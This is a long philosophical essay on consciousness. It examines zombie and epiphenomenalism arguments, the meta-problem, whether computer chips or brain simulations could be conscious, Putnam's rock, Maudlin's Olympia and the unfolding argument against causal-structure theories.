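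Perry's objection is a good reason to think that our world is not like that, but a weaker reason to think that no world could be. A dualist can say that headaches cause people to take aspirin here and that something else does in the zombie world. Sepetyi suggests that an extra physical force might have the effects that experience has here, or that random quantum events might, by an enormous coincidence, always turn out as they would have with experience. A demon might also keep a copy of our world running one minute behind ours and correct every deviation. These stories are far-fetched, but the zombie argument requires only a possible world. If the substitute is an extra physical force, the twin is no longer an exact duplicate. But it still has everything physical that we have, and adding a force seems unlikely to remove someone's experience.

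Nigel Thomas asks whether the zombie twin is mistaken, lying, or telling the truth when it says that it loves the smell of coffee, and he argues that every answer leads to serious trouble. The twin doesn't seem to be lying, since nothing in its brain corresponds to an intention to deceive. If it is telling the truth, its words must refer to a brain state, as Balog thinks, and then the coffee drinker's words might too. Most dualists would say that the twin is mistaken, but then the same process leads the twin into error and the coffee drinker to the truth.

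### Kirk on attending to idle qualia

To decide whether today's coffee smells better than yesterday's, a coffee drinker has to store information about yesterday's smell, retrieve it and compare it with today's. At each step, one event changes another. In *Zapping the Zombies*, Kirk asks how anyone could do this if epiphenomenalism were true and people consisted only of working bodies and inert qualia. The qualia could not affect the body, and they could not affect one another because physical events would already cause each of them. So the body would have to do all the comparing, and Kirk asks what would make its activity a comparison of *qualia*.

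Kirk imagines a zombie twin, Zob, whose world's laws change so that the visual processes in Zob's brain produce moving pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match those processes feature by feature, just as inert qualia would. Zob never looks at his soles, and nobody would say that he is attending to the pictures or thinking about them. If non-physical qualia replaced the pictures, they would match his brain processes in the same way, and he would be even less able to notice them. Kirk concludes that people with inert qualia could not attend to, compare or remember them. Since epiphenomenalists think that we do all these things, he argues that their view is incoherent. He also thinks that anyone who can conceive of zombies must be able to conceive of epiphenomenalism, by adding inert qualia to the zombies. If so, the idea of a zombie is incoherent too.

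The pictures do show that a thought must do more than match something to be about it. Howard Robinson has suggested that a thought could be about an experience if both come from the same brain process and the thought leads to appropriate behaviour. But Zob's thoughts and the pictures on his feet also come from the same brain process. A better reply is that there is something it is like to have an experience, but not to have a picture on one's foot. This difference is important, but it doesn't explain how a body's activity could be about the experience.

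Sepetyi mostly accepts that Kirk's world of inert qualia is incoherent, but denies that believers in zombies have to accept that such a world is possible. Kirk assumes that thinking and attending are physical, but a dualist can hold that they are as non-physical as the smell of coffee. An experience could then cause a thought within the non-physical mind, even if nothing in that mind affected the body.

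Kirk could stipulate that the qualia we add to the zombie world have no effects at all, even on thoughts. Sepetyi replies that the people in that world would have no thoughts about their experiences, although they would be just like us physically and in how everything seemed to them. He compares them to someone who hallucinates a table where there happens to be one. The hallucination might look exactly like the real table, but it isn't a perception of it, because the table didn't cause it. So adding inert qualia to the zombie world produces a world that is odd but not contradictory.

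Kirk later argued that nobody can have an experience without being in some contact with it, and Chalmers agrees. On this view, anyone who had the added qualia would also be aware of them. Sepetyi answers that the awareness would then be an aspect of the experience, not an effect of it, just as a polygon's angles are not an effect of its sides. In that case, Kirk was wrong to say that people could not be aware of inert qualia. Sepetyi's answer works only for present experiences, because remembering yesterday's coffee can't be an aspect of yesterday's experience. For memories, he relies on his earlier reply.

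I think Sepetyi's reply succeeds, but dualists who use it must either let experience affect the brain or place much of our thinking outside the brain, along with experiences such as the smell of coffee. If thinking isn't physical, Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons is also weakened. It assumes that Joe's beliefs depend on how his brain functions, so that he still sincerely believes his experience is vivid after it has faded. Sepetyi reports that Chalmers gave up this assumption a year after he published *The Conscious Mind*.

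### Yudkowsky on what makes us talk about consciousness

Even if the coffee drinker has non-physical thoughts about her experience, she writes her book with her physical fingers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this point to argue against the possibility of zombies in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) and again in a shorter version, *Zombies Redacted*. He suggests zombies are easy to imagine because we picture consciousness as a silent inner listener. When someone opens the fridge and thinks she has run out of orange juice, the same words could seemingly run through her head with nobody there to hear them. But she can also think "I am aware of my awareness" and say it aloud, and it would be strange if she still said this without the listener.

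He compares people who believe that experience has no effects to someone who pokes at a black box left by aliens, gets no reaction and decides that the box has no effects, forgetting that she can see it and feel its weight. If a box really had no effects, it could be in her living room and she would never know.

Yudkowsky argues that, according to epiphenomenalism, the redness of red is separate from the physical process that makes Chalmers write about it, and has no effect on that process. The part of Chalmers that does the writing is the same in the zombie world, where what it writes is false. Yudkowsky calls this part "deranged" and thinks that its books could be true in our world only by a miracle. It would be much simpler if whatever makes us talk about consciousness were the thing we are talking about.

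This is a strong objection to epiphenomenalism, since we would not expect someone's talk about tigers to be accurate if it had nothing to do with tigers. But it isn't an argument for physicalism. Yudkowsky grants that Descartes's theory, on which a soul causes the talk, is simpler than epiphenomenalism. The objection also doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable. Yudkowsky compares belief in zombies to the belief that all odd numbers are prime, which looks plausible until one reaches 9. But anyone can check that 9 is not prime, whereas a zombie who writes philosophy is only very hard to believe in. *Zombies! Zombies?* also mistakenly used "epiphenomenalism" as the name for the conclusion of the zombie argument, but the argument leaves interactionism and Russellian monism open.

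### Acquaintance

Yudkowsky assumes that we can't know about something that has no effects. Chalmers denies this for experience. He thinks that just having an experience puts us in direct touch with it, a relation he calls acquaintance. This doesn't require a chain of causes to carry information to us, as seeing a tiger does. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he adds that an experience is part of what makes up a belief about it. The coffee drinker's belief about the smell therefore contains an experience that her twin lacks, so the twin doesn't share that belief, even though the twin says the same words.

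If this is right, she can know that she has experience even if the experience has no effects. But this doesn't explain why her *words* are true. Chalmers himself presents this problem as an argument for illusionism. If we can explain our inclination to say certain things about consciousness without mentioning consciousness, it would be a coincidence if those things were true. That is hard to believe, so perhaps they aren't true.

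An epiphenomenalist can reply that laws of nature link brain states to experiences, so it is no accident that someone who says she is in pain is in pain. This removes the coincidence within our world, but the laws could have been different. We might have had no experience, or felt pleasure whenever we complained of pain, and we would have said the same things. Chalmers admits that it is hard not to feel that we have been lucky.

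Acquaintance is also a mysterious relation. Joseph Levine thinks it is the key to understanding consciousness, but in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) he finds it unclear how acquaintance with what we experience can provide data for a theory of experience.

### Giving experience something to do

An interactionist can give a simpler answer, that the smell of coffee helped to cause the book. In one modern version, non-physical consciousness collapses the quantum wave function, making one of several possible outcomes actual. But interactionists have to reject causal closure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this conflicts with the empirical evidence.

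A further problem for the quantum version is that the collapse doesn't seem to explain why the coffee drinker says "I am conscious." Suppose she says it in most branches of the wave function before the collapse. Consciousness selects one branch, but as Chalmers points out, she would also have said it in many of the others.

He argues more generally that the paradox can return even if experience affects the brain. For example, a non-physical mind made of ectoplasm might affect the brain by carrying out a computation. We could then explain everything the person says by describing the computation, without mentioning that experience carries it out. Something else might have carried out the same computation, and the person would have made the same claims.

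Russellian monists can keep causal closure because, on their view, experience, or something from which it arises, underlies every physical cause. But physics explains what we say by describing only the structure of these causes. Something else could have underlain the same structure, so it seems lucky that experience does.

Mørch, in *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, defends a view that may avoid this kind of luck, on which experiences have causal powers by their very nature. In a strong version that Chalmers describes, nothing but experience could play the causal role that experience plays in us. Our claims about experience would then be no coincidence. But zombies would be impossible, because without experience nothing could move their lips and fingers as ours move. A dualist who accepts this version can no longer use zombies to argue against physicalism.

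### The meta-problem

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes come with experience. The meta-problem, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. People say they can't see how consciousness could be physical, or that a robot could do everything they do and feel nothing. Saying such things is behaviour, which scientists can in principle explain by finding the mechanism that produces it.

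To keep the question neutral, Chalmers asks for an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness. It only has to explain why we judge that we have *some* special property that is hard to explain in physical terms. A zombie might make that judgement too.

Any intelligent system needs a model of its own states, but that alone doesn't explain why our experience seems mysterious to us. We also represent our own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and they don't seem mysterious in the same way. Chalmers tentatively proposes that our model of perception leaves out the mechanism. The brain represents an apple as having a simple quality, redness, and represents itself as simply aware of that quality. A well-designed robot might find the same shortcut useful, and then insist that its awareness of red was nothing like the activity of its circuits.

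Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a very simple program of this sort around a theorem prover. It produces reports that share some of the structure of our reports about experience, although most people would deny that it is conscious.

Illusionists think a complete explanation of this kind would leave nothing else to explain. They compare it to explaining belief in gods without mentioning any gods, which seems to remove our reason for sharing the belief. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) challenges realists, who think that experience is real, to say what could justify their confidence in it after someone had explained all their intuitions about it. He calls this the "hard meta-problem" and expects any answer to need extravagant metaphysics.

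Chalmers replies that an explanation can leave something out without showing that it doesn't exist. A neuroscientist could explain a woman's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing only her brain. The same brain activity could have occurred without a table, but if a table caused it, her belief is reasonable. To debunk belief in experience, illusionists need to show that experience neither causes nor makes up any part of the process that leads to the belief.

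This seems a good reply for anyone who gives experience a causal role, but it helps an epiphenomenalist much less, since they have to rely on acquaintance. Chalmers now thinks that the most promising theories for people who believe in experience are those in which experience carries out the processes behind our judgements. He says that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist. David Papineau is a materialist but not an illusionist. In his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he welcomes the attention to these intuitions but denies that they come from the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts.

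Realists can also use the meta-problem to test theories. If a mechanism produces experience, it should be central to explaining what we say about experience. Chalmers thinks this is a challenge for IIT and for biological theories, because a silicon duplicate that lacked experience would make the same claims. Global workspace theory, which says that experience is information in a "workspace" that many brain systems can draw on, does better, since people can report only information that is widely available in the brain. But the theory doesn't yet explain why people find their experience puzzling.

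### Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem about computer chips

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, start from the idea that consciousness makes a difference to what a system does, and they conclude that AI systems on present-day chips are not conscious. They call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if it affects how a system's states change over time. A heavy box in the boot of a car is dynamically relevant to how the car moves, while the colour of the seats is not. To make this exact, they use a "reference theory", such as neuroscience or quantum theory, which describes the system without mentioning consciousness. Their condition is that whenever a system is conscious,

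actual course of its states ≠ course that the reference theory predicts.

Engineers check a processor in two stages. Before production, they use simulations and formal methods to make sure that the design will carry out the specified computations, despite effects such as electrons tunnelling through a transistor's insulating layer. After production, they test the chips themselves. In outline, the proof is:

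1. Suppose that a chip which has passed these checks is conscious while running a program.
2. Its computational states follow the specification, and physics without consciousness would have taken it through the same computational states.
3. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computational states. So a chip that exactly followed physics without consciousness would be conscious too.
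4. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system exactly follows physics without consciousness.
5. So the chip is not conscious.

Real chips sometimes make errors that these checks miss. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that such errors are probably random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic. The theorem doesn't apply to brains, because nobody designs or tests them to follow a specification.

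Supporters of IIT, for example, could question step 3, because they think that experience depends on a chip's physical structure and not on its computation. But the argument depends most on the premise of dynamical relevance. Kleiner and Ludwig don't claim to have established this premise, but they argue that the science of consciousness may depend on it. When a subject presses a button to report that she saw a shape, researchers can learn about her experience from the report only if the experience affects whether she presses the button. Kleiner and Ludwig think that physicalists can accept the premise as easily as dualists can.

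The premise is much stronger than this argument suggests. If seeing the shape is a brain process, then it makes the subject press the button, and her brain still does exactly what physics predicts, because a complete physical description of her brain includes that process.

Kleiner and Ludwig give the example of a simple circuit model that treats a resistor's resistance as fixed. Heating the resistor changes its resistance, so temperature makes the circuit depart from the model. It doesn't make the atoms depart from quantum theory, which already covers their motion. The theorem requires consciousness to make a system depart from quantum theory as well. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that the reference theories agree with one another, and they prove from this that if consciousness makes a system depart from any of them, it also makes the system depart from the most fundamental one. In practice,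 they say, we can think of that theory as quantum theory. So the premise implies that quantum theory, applied without consciousness, makes false predictions about every conscious being.

Some interactionists believe this. Most physicalists have no reason to, and the evidence for causal closure counts against it. Kleiner and Ludwig acknowledge that the mathematics of IIT doesn't satisfy their condition, because it takes a system's physical behaviour as given and doesn't change it. They suggest that IIT may need new mathematics, but one could just as well conclude that a theory of consciousness doesn't have to meet the condition.

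They also infer that if an AI system says it is conscious, this can't be because it is conscious. That follows only if experience would have to disturb the computation to cause the report. A functionalist who thinks experience *is* part of the computation can say that experience causes the report in the ordinary way.

### Other minds and evolution

A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash because measles causes the rash. If experience has no physical effects, nobody can tell in this way that the coffee drinker is enjoying the smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers may count this against the possibility of zombies, while others, such as Keith Campbell, may count it in favour because they think we really are ignorant of other people's minds. An epiphenomenalist can still reason from her own case. Her brain states come with experience, and it would be very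 odd if a law of nature applied only to her. This inference is sensible for other humans, but it rests on a single example and becomes less secure the more a being's brain differs from hers.

Functionalists who define experience as a causal role have the opposite difficulty. Chalmers reports Thomas Nagel's objection that this view fails to explain why anyone ever worried about whether other people have minds. People do not worry in the same way about whether their friends' brains perform the right functions.

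Evolution raises a similar question. Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger argue that nobody has credibly explained why conscious creatures evolved when equally intelligent zombies might have done just as well. Chalmers answers that the laws linking brains to experience may be fundamental. If so, any animal that evolved the right kind of brain would have had experience, whether or not experience was useful.

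This explains why experience exists, but not why it suits our behaviour so well. Burning a hand hurts, and we pull it away. If experience has no effects, natural selection could favour pulling the hand away but not the pain itself. People would behave the same way if burns felt delightful. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the laws of nature happen to match unpleasant feelings with things animals avoid. Interactionists and most physicalists can give the more obvious explanation, that pain evolved because it makes animals pull away.

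## Whether simulating a brain reproduces what the brain does

Suppose that a computer simulates every neuron in the coffee drinker's brain. It says that it loves the smell, but it would say this whether or not it experienced any smell. John Searle doubted that such a machine would have a mind. He argued that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet, and he saw no reason why minds should be different.

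### Storms, stars and sums

Seth agrees that simulating something doesn't usually produce it. Rainstorms and digestion involve particular materials, such as water and food, and particular causal powers, such as the force of the wind. A computer that forecasts the weather has none of these. He says we can be sure that a simulation produces the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing. Assuming that computation is enough for experience means assuming computational functionalism, the view in dispute.

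Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that simulating a brain doesn't reproduce its experience, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space-time around it as the star's mass would. They think experience, like mass, is a property that some physical systems have because of their real causal powers. A simulated brain has only simulated powers, and even its Φ is only simulated. The computer running the simulation has a real Φ, but they expect it to be low.

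Functionalists can accept all this about storms and stars, because simulation does reproduce some other things. A program that simulates someone adding two numbers really adds them. Seth accepts that computers play a version of chess, and that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may be intelligent. The disagreement is about whether experience is more like addition, which a simulation can reproduce, or more like a storm, which it can't.

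In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Flying is not an organisational invariant, since an aeroplane can keep the same pattern while standing on the ground. Digestion is not one either, because if someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same way, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Chalmers thinks that most properties are not organisational invariants but that most mental properties are. He argues that learning and believing survive such changes because they are largely matters of causal role. For his claim that experience survives too, he relies on his arguments about replacing neurons.

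Searle's storm analogy therefore adds little to the dispute. It doesn't explain why experience should be like a storm, and anyone convinced by the replacement arguments has a reason to think it isn't.

Some functionalists reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth correctly answers that this reply assumes a simulated person can feel something.

### What a computer can have in common with a brain

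In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) think that Searle's objection sounds stronger than it is because the word "simulation" is used for several different relations.

| Relation to the brain | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Describing it | Symbols that someone can read as being about the brain, such as a file listing all its connections |
| Simulating it | A process whose states an observer interprets as states of the brain, as meteorologists interpret numbers as air pressure |
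| Implementing its computation | Physical states that follow the rules of the computation for every input and disturbance the rules cover, and not just on one run |
| Realising its organisation | The same, with the further condition that these states are real divisions in the system, which make a difference to what it does, and not groupings that an observer has chosen |
| Duplicating it | The same organisation and the same physical make-up |

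Searle is right that a simulated brain isn't a duplicate of a brain, but functionalists never said it was. Kanai and Ma argue that experience requires realisation. Whether a particular simulation also realises the brain's organisation depends on how the computer works, not on whether we call it a simulation. Seth uses some of these words differently. For him, implementing a brain mechanism means building it with more of its physical detail, for example in brain-like hardware, and he asks whether that would realise consciousness.

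Existing simulations of nervous systems fall far short of the one in the thought experiment. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues describe a model of a fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections, based on a map of a real fly's brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and help to start feeding. But the model treats neurons as simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and it leaves out most of their chemistry. In 2025 Rin Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They used more realistic neurons but had no complete map of a mouse's cortex to copy. A human brain has about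 86 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped all their connections. A functional duplicate would also have to match what each neuron would do in circumstances that never arise.

### Putnam's rock

If running the right computation is enough for experience, there must be a fact about which computation a system is running. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every computation of a certain simple kind, which would make it empty to claim that brains run a special one. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and answers it.

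A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. He compared it with an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Light and gravity from outside are always changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. s<sub>1</sub> stands for all the states it passes through in the first minute, s<sub>2</sub> for those in the second, and so on.

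| Minute beginning at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock is in | s<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>3</sub> | s<sub>4</sub> | s<sub>5</sub> | s<sub>6</sub> | s<sub>7</sub> |
| We label this | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Under these labels, "A" means being in s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>, and "B" means being in one of the others. The rock alternates between A and B, just as the automaton does. We could have chosen labels to match any other sequence, so if matching a sequence is enough to run an automaton, the rock runs every automaton of this kind. Searle similarly claimed that someone could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

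Chalmers replies that a system runs a computation only if it would also have followed the rules in other circumstances. The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered an unlabeled state, so its change from A to B was not reliable. Second, an automaton can have rules for states that it never enters on a particular run. This one might, for example, alternate between C and D if started in C. No state of the rock corresponds to C, so nothing makes it true that the rock would have gone from C to D.

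But Chalmers also shows that Putnam's argument is easy to repair. He gives the rock a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. He labels the clock's successive states A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Then if the system were in C, it would go to D. So anything with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

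Adding inputs doesn't solve the problem completely. A device that prints 0 whatever number it receives behaves outwardly like one that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If we add a dial to the first device, and a recorder that lists all its inputs, we can label each possible list with the state the second device would have reached after the same inputs. These labels follow all the rules for testing primes, although the first device never tests whether a number is prime. The same labelling works for any system with the right outward behaviour, so functionalism would turn into behaviourism, and even Block's lookup machine might count as having a mind.

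Chalmers solves this by requiring functional organisation in the sense he uses for brains, with a rule for each component. Each component must be a separate region of the system, and the rules must hold for every combination of states the components could be in. The device with the recorder fails this test because it has no separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the prime-tester do.

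One loophole remains for a system with three parts, each of which records the previous states of all three and the latest input. We can again choose labels that fit. But the records triple in length at every step, so after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times their original length, and the system would be larger than the known universe. The loophole hardly matters to Chalmers, whose principle is limited to the actual laws of nature, but strict functionalists must either accept that this absurd system would have a mind or find a better definition. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

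A stricter definition may exclude more than functionalists want. Seth mentions a bucket of water whose molecules might briefly mirror the organisation of a brain if someone divided them up in the right way. The philosopher Derek Shiller proposes to exclude the bucket by requiring, among other things, that parts play their roles because of their own causal powers. He argues that his requirements also exclude current artificial neural networks.

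A single system can also run two complicated computations at once. Chalmers accepts that if each were enough for a mind, the system would have two minds, as a powerful computer might if it ran two programs. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, thinks such cases undermine the claim that computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers's answer seems reasonable for two programs that use different parts of a computer's memory, but it is harder to accept if the same events in the same transistors make up two minds, one under each way of interpreting those events as a computation.

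Chalmers's reply to Putnam is convincing as an account of computation. If it is also the basis for an account of experience, then, surprisingly, what someone feels now would depend partly on what her brain would have done if things had gone differently. Bishop (2002) presses this point in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He gives up Putnam's claim that the rock runs the whole automaton and argues only that, for a limited time, every open system matches the sequence of states that the automaton goes through on a particular run. If only actual events matter to experience, functionalists need some other way to distinguish that sequence in a brain from the same sequence in a rock.

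### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already turned this worry into an argument. He doesn't appeal to the feeling that water pipes or old beer cans can't be conscious, because he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons can be. He argues that three claims can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency:** For each kind of experience there is some program, and some input, such that any machine has that experience while it runs the program on that input.
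- **Necessity:** Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
- **Supervenience:** What a system experiences at a time depends only on its physical activity at that time. Placing an inert object next to it, with no causal connection to it, can neither create an experience nor remove one.

Suppose a machine called Klara runs the program for smelling coffee and can respond correctly to any input. Someone records the states Klara goes through on one input and builds a second machine, Olympia, to go through the same states in the same order. Olympia works like a music box, with a moving arm that sets off each state in turn, whatever the input is.

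Olympia can do only one thing, so functionalists will say that it isn't computing and has no experience. The builder then adds machinery, which *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* describes as a copy of Klara beside each of Olympia's states, ready to take over if the input differs from the recorded one. The enlarged machine responds correctly to every input, so it runs the program and, according to the sufficiency claim, smells coffee. But on the recorded input, none of the copies does anything. The physical activity is the same as before the builder added them, so according to the supervenience claim, the experience should be the same too.

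The argument also works in reverse. If someone jams the links to the copies of Klara, the machine can no longer respond to other inputs, so it stops computing. It is hard to believe that jamming unused links could end the experience of a smell.

Functionalists can deny that Olympia computes even with the extra machinery. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that in a real computation the input must actively cause what happens. Olympia's arm would move the same way whatever the input, so the input doesn't cause the activity, even with the idle copies added. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* also defends computational theories, by distinguishing an algorithm for computing something from the actual computations. Barnes's reply seems good because it gives a reason to deny that Olympia computes without making experience depend on unused machinery. But it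 adds a condition to Chalmers's definition, and functionalists who accept it must say which causes count.

They can also reject the supervenience claim. The links to the copies of Klara are physically present even when nothing uses them, just as a smoke alarm is working even when there is no fire. On this view, experience depends on what a system is ready to do as well as on what it is doing. The view is consistent, but pain, unlike the protection a smoke alarm gives, seems to be something that happens to a person.

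Kanai and Ma try to exclude the idle copies of Klara by requiring that the parts of a system which would respond to a change also help produce its present state. A computer that keeps updating a stored number meets this requirement, because the number affects every later step whether or not anyone changes it. The copies contribute nothing to the present state, so Kanai and Ma don't count them as part of the system's organisation.

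But ordinary brains also contain many parts that are idle at any given moment, such as neurons that would fire only if the coffee smelled burnt. If these neurons don't count towards the brain's organisation, that organisation shrinks and grows with the brain's activity and no longer includes everything the brain could do next. If they do count, it isn't clear why the copies of Klara shouldn't. Kanai and Ma could reply that a neuron's silence affects its neighbours. That may be true of many neurons, but the builder could make each copy's silence have an effect too, for example by letting Olympia's arm move on only after it receives a signal that the copy has found nothing wrong.

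### Replaying a brain

In 2022 the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum raised a similar problem with living neurons, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness? A thought experiment*. Suppose scientists record exactly when each of the coffee drinker's neurons fires while she smells her coffee, and a device later makes every neuron fire again at those times. If her experience depends only on her brain activity, she should smell coffee again. Now suppose they block all the connections between her neurons. The device still makes each neuron fire on time, so the activity is the same, but no neuron affects any other. They could even move the neurons to different cities. Hardly anyone would expect these scattered cells to experience the smell of coffee.

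The case is closer to Olympia if the neurons are still connected and the device acts only when a neuron is about to depart from the recording. Suppose the coffee drinker happens to smell the same coffee in exactly the same way. Her neurons cause one another to fire as usual, none departs from the recording, and the device never acts. But if anything had gone differently, the device would have forced her neurons back to the recorded pattern. If her experience depends on how her brain would have responded to other events, the device has taken away that experience without ever acting.

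*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of worry among its fourteen challenges to digital consciousness. It summarises the objection as the claim that computation depends on counterfactuals (facts about what would have happened if things had been different) and consciousness does not.

Functionalists can avoid the strangest results by saying, as Barnes does, that actual causes matter. The coffee drinker then keeps her experience while the device stands by and loses it when the scientists block the connections. But on any one occasion her neurons actually cause one another to fire in only one pattern, so functionalists who agree with Barnes need another way to rule out rocks and buckets, perhaps by requiring the right causal connections between separate parts. Those who keep Chalmers's definition unchanged must accept that the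 idle device removes her experience.

Supporters of IIT have to accept the same result. Φ depends on what would follow from every possible state of the neurons, and with the device in place, the recorded pattern would follow from all of them. So the neurons can no longer affect one another, even though nothing has interfered with them. IIT's supporters already say that disabling a silent neuron can change experience, so their answer is consistent, but it requires them to reject Maudlin's supervenience claim.

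The example also challenges biological theorists, who never thought that computation was enough for consciousness, because the neurons in it are alive throughout. They burn energy, repair themselves and fire as they always did, even when they are in different cities. To deny that they smell coffee, a biological theorist has to say that living neurons also need the right organisation. She then has to say whether that organisation consists only of actual causes or also includes what the neurons would have done in other circumstances.

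Identity theorists have to decide what the brain state includes. If smelling coffee is just a pattern of firing, the scattered neurons have that experience. Including the connections is more plausible, but then identity theorists have to explain what the connections contribute when a device is ready to override them. Dualists have to decide too, because a law linking brains to experience must be stated in terms of either what neurons do or what they would do under other conditions.

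### Kanai and Ma's conditional result

Kanai and Ma use a small example to show what realising an organisation involves. A system has two units, x and y, which can each be on or off. At each step, x takes y's previous state, and y takes x's previous state, or the opposite state if an outside input is on. An observer sees only x.

Three imitations of this system all produce the right outputs. One is a machine with two memory cells that follow the same rules. Another machine has a fresh pair of units for every step, so y is a different piece of hardware at each step, and the machine can run only for a fixed number of steps. The third is a table that lists the right output for every sequence of inputs. The three differ when someone forces y to stay on. In the machine with two memory cells, this means fixing one cell, and everything afterwards changes as it would in the original. In the machine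 with fresh units, it means fixing a whole row of them. The table need not contain anything that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the machine with two memory cells realises the original's organisation.

They then prove a theorem. In outline:

1. Suppose that a certain property of experience depends only on a system's own causal and computational organisation.
2. Suppose that a machine realises the organisation of a conscious brain.
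3. Then the machine and the brain have that property in common.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They think their work is valuable because it makes precise what "the same organisation" means. It improves on Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance by adding the condition that a system's states must be its own. Applying this condition requires identifying which divisions of a computer are its own, and Kanai and Ma don't yet have a method for doing this in a complicated machine.

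No machine will match a brain exactly, so they also give an approximate version. If the organisations of the two systems differ by less than ε, their experiences differ by less than

L × ε

where L measures how sensitive experience is to small changes in organisation. This requires a further assumption, that a tiny change in organisation never makes a large difference to experience. Supporters of IIT have reason to doubt this, since they think that a slight weakening of the links between the two halves of a brain could suddenly split one experience into two.

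A biological theorist can reply to the theorem in several ways. She can deny that experience depends only on organisation, as Seth does in the stronger version of his view, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. She can also accept that organisation is what matters but count metabolism and self-repair as part of it. Kanai and Ma agree that if these processes matter, a simulation without them fails, but they ask her to say what causal role they play in experience. Seth has not yet explained this.

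As with Block's view, there is also the question of how detailed the description of a brain has to be. IIT's supporters choose the level with the most integrated information, usually starting with a computer's physical components, whereas Kanai and Ma suggest that a combination of many components might be a better unit. They also allow that a system could have experiences at more than one level at once, so a computer might support a simulated brain's experience regardless of what its transistors supported. They leave the choice of level open, since the theorem compares two systems only after someone has chosen a level. A biological theorist who thinks that ions matter and a functionalist who thinks that neurons are enough could therefore accept the theorem but disagree about whether a particular simulation smells coffee.

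## Whether experiments can separate theories when behaviour is held fixed

When experimenters show a picture of a cat to one of a person's eyes and a picture of a house to the other, she usually sees the cat for a few seconds, then the house, then the cat again, rather than a mixture. This effect, binocular rivalry, is useful for studying consciousness because the experience changes while the pictures stay the same. She presses a button at each switch, and the experimenters look for brain activity that changes at the same moments.

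When subjects report their experiences by pressing a button, a theory of consciousness passes the test if it predicts the reported experience from their brain activity. Some experimenters instead use involuntary eye movements that have matched people's reports in the past, but these are behaviour too. A zombie, a silicon duplicate or a well-made simulation would press the same buttons and move its eyes in the same way, so it is hard to see how an experiment could show whether it experiences anything.

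### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) turned this difficulty into an objection to what they call causal structure theories, according to which experience depends on how the parts of a system interact. These theories include IIT and Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, according to which a person consciously sees something when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.

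A network is recurrent if signals can travel round a loop, and feed-forward if they only travel onwards. According to IIT, a feed-forward network has a Φ of zero. But mathematicians have proved that for any recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any desired accuracy. Doerig and colleagues call converting a recurrent network into its feed-forward equivalent "unfolding".

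Kanai and Ma's pair of units is small enough to unfold by hand. As before, x copies y, and y copies x when an outside signal is off and takes the opposite state to x when it is on. An observer sees only x. Both units are off at the start, and the signal is on at the first and fourth steps.

| Step | Signal | x | y | Units that hold x and y in the unfolded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | off | off | Pair 0 |
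| 1 | on | off | on | Pair 1 |
| 2 | off | on | off | Pair 2 |
| 3 | off | off | on | Pair 3 |
| 4 | on | on | on | Pair 4 |

In the recurrent system, the same two units go through every row of the table. The unfolded network is Kanai and Ma's machine with a new pair of units for every step, ten units here. Each pair sets the states of the next. The observer looks at pair 1 at the first step, pair 2 at the second, and so on. In both systems x goes off, on, off, on, and the two would also match for any other sequence of signals.

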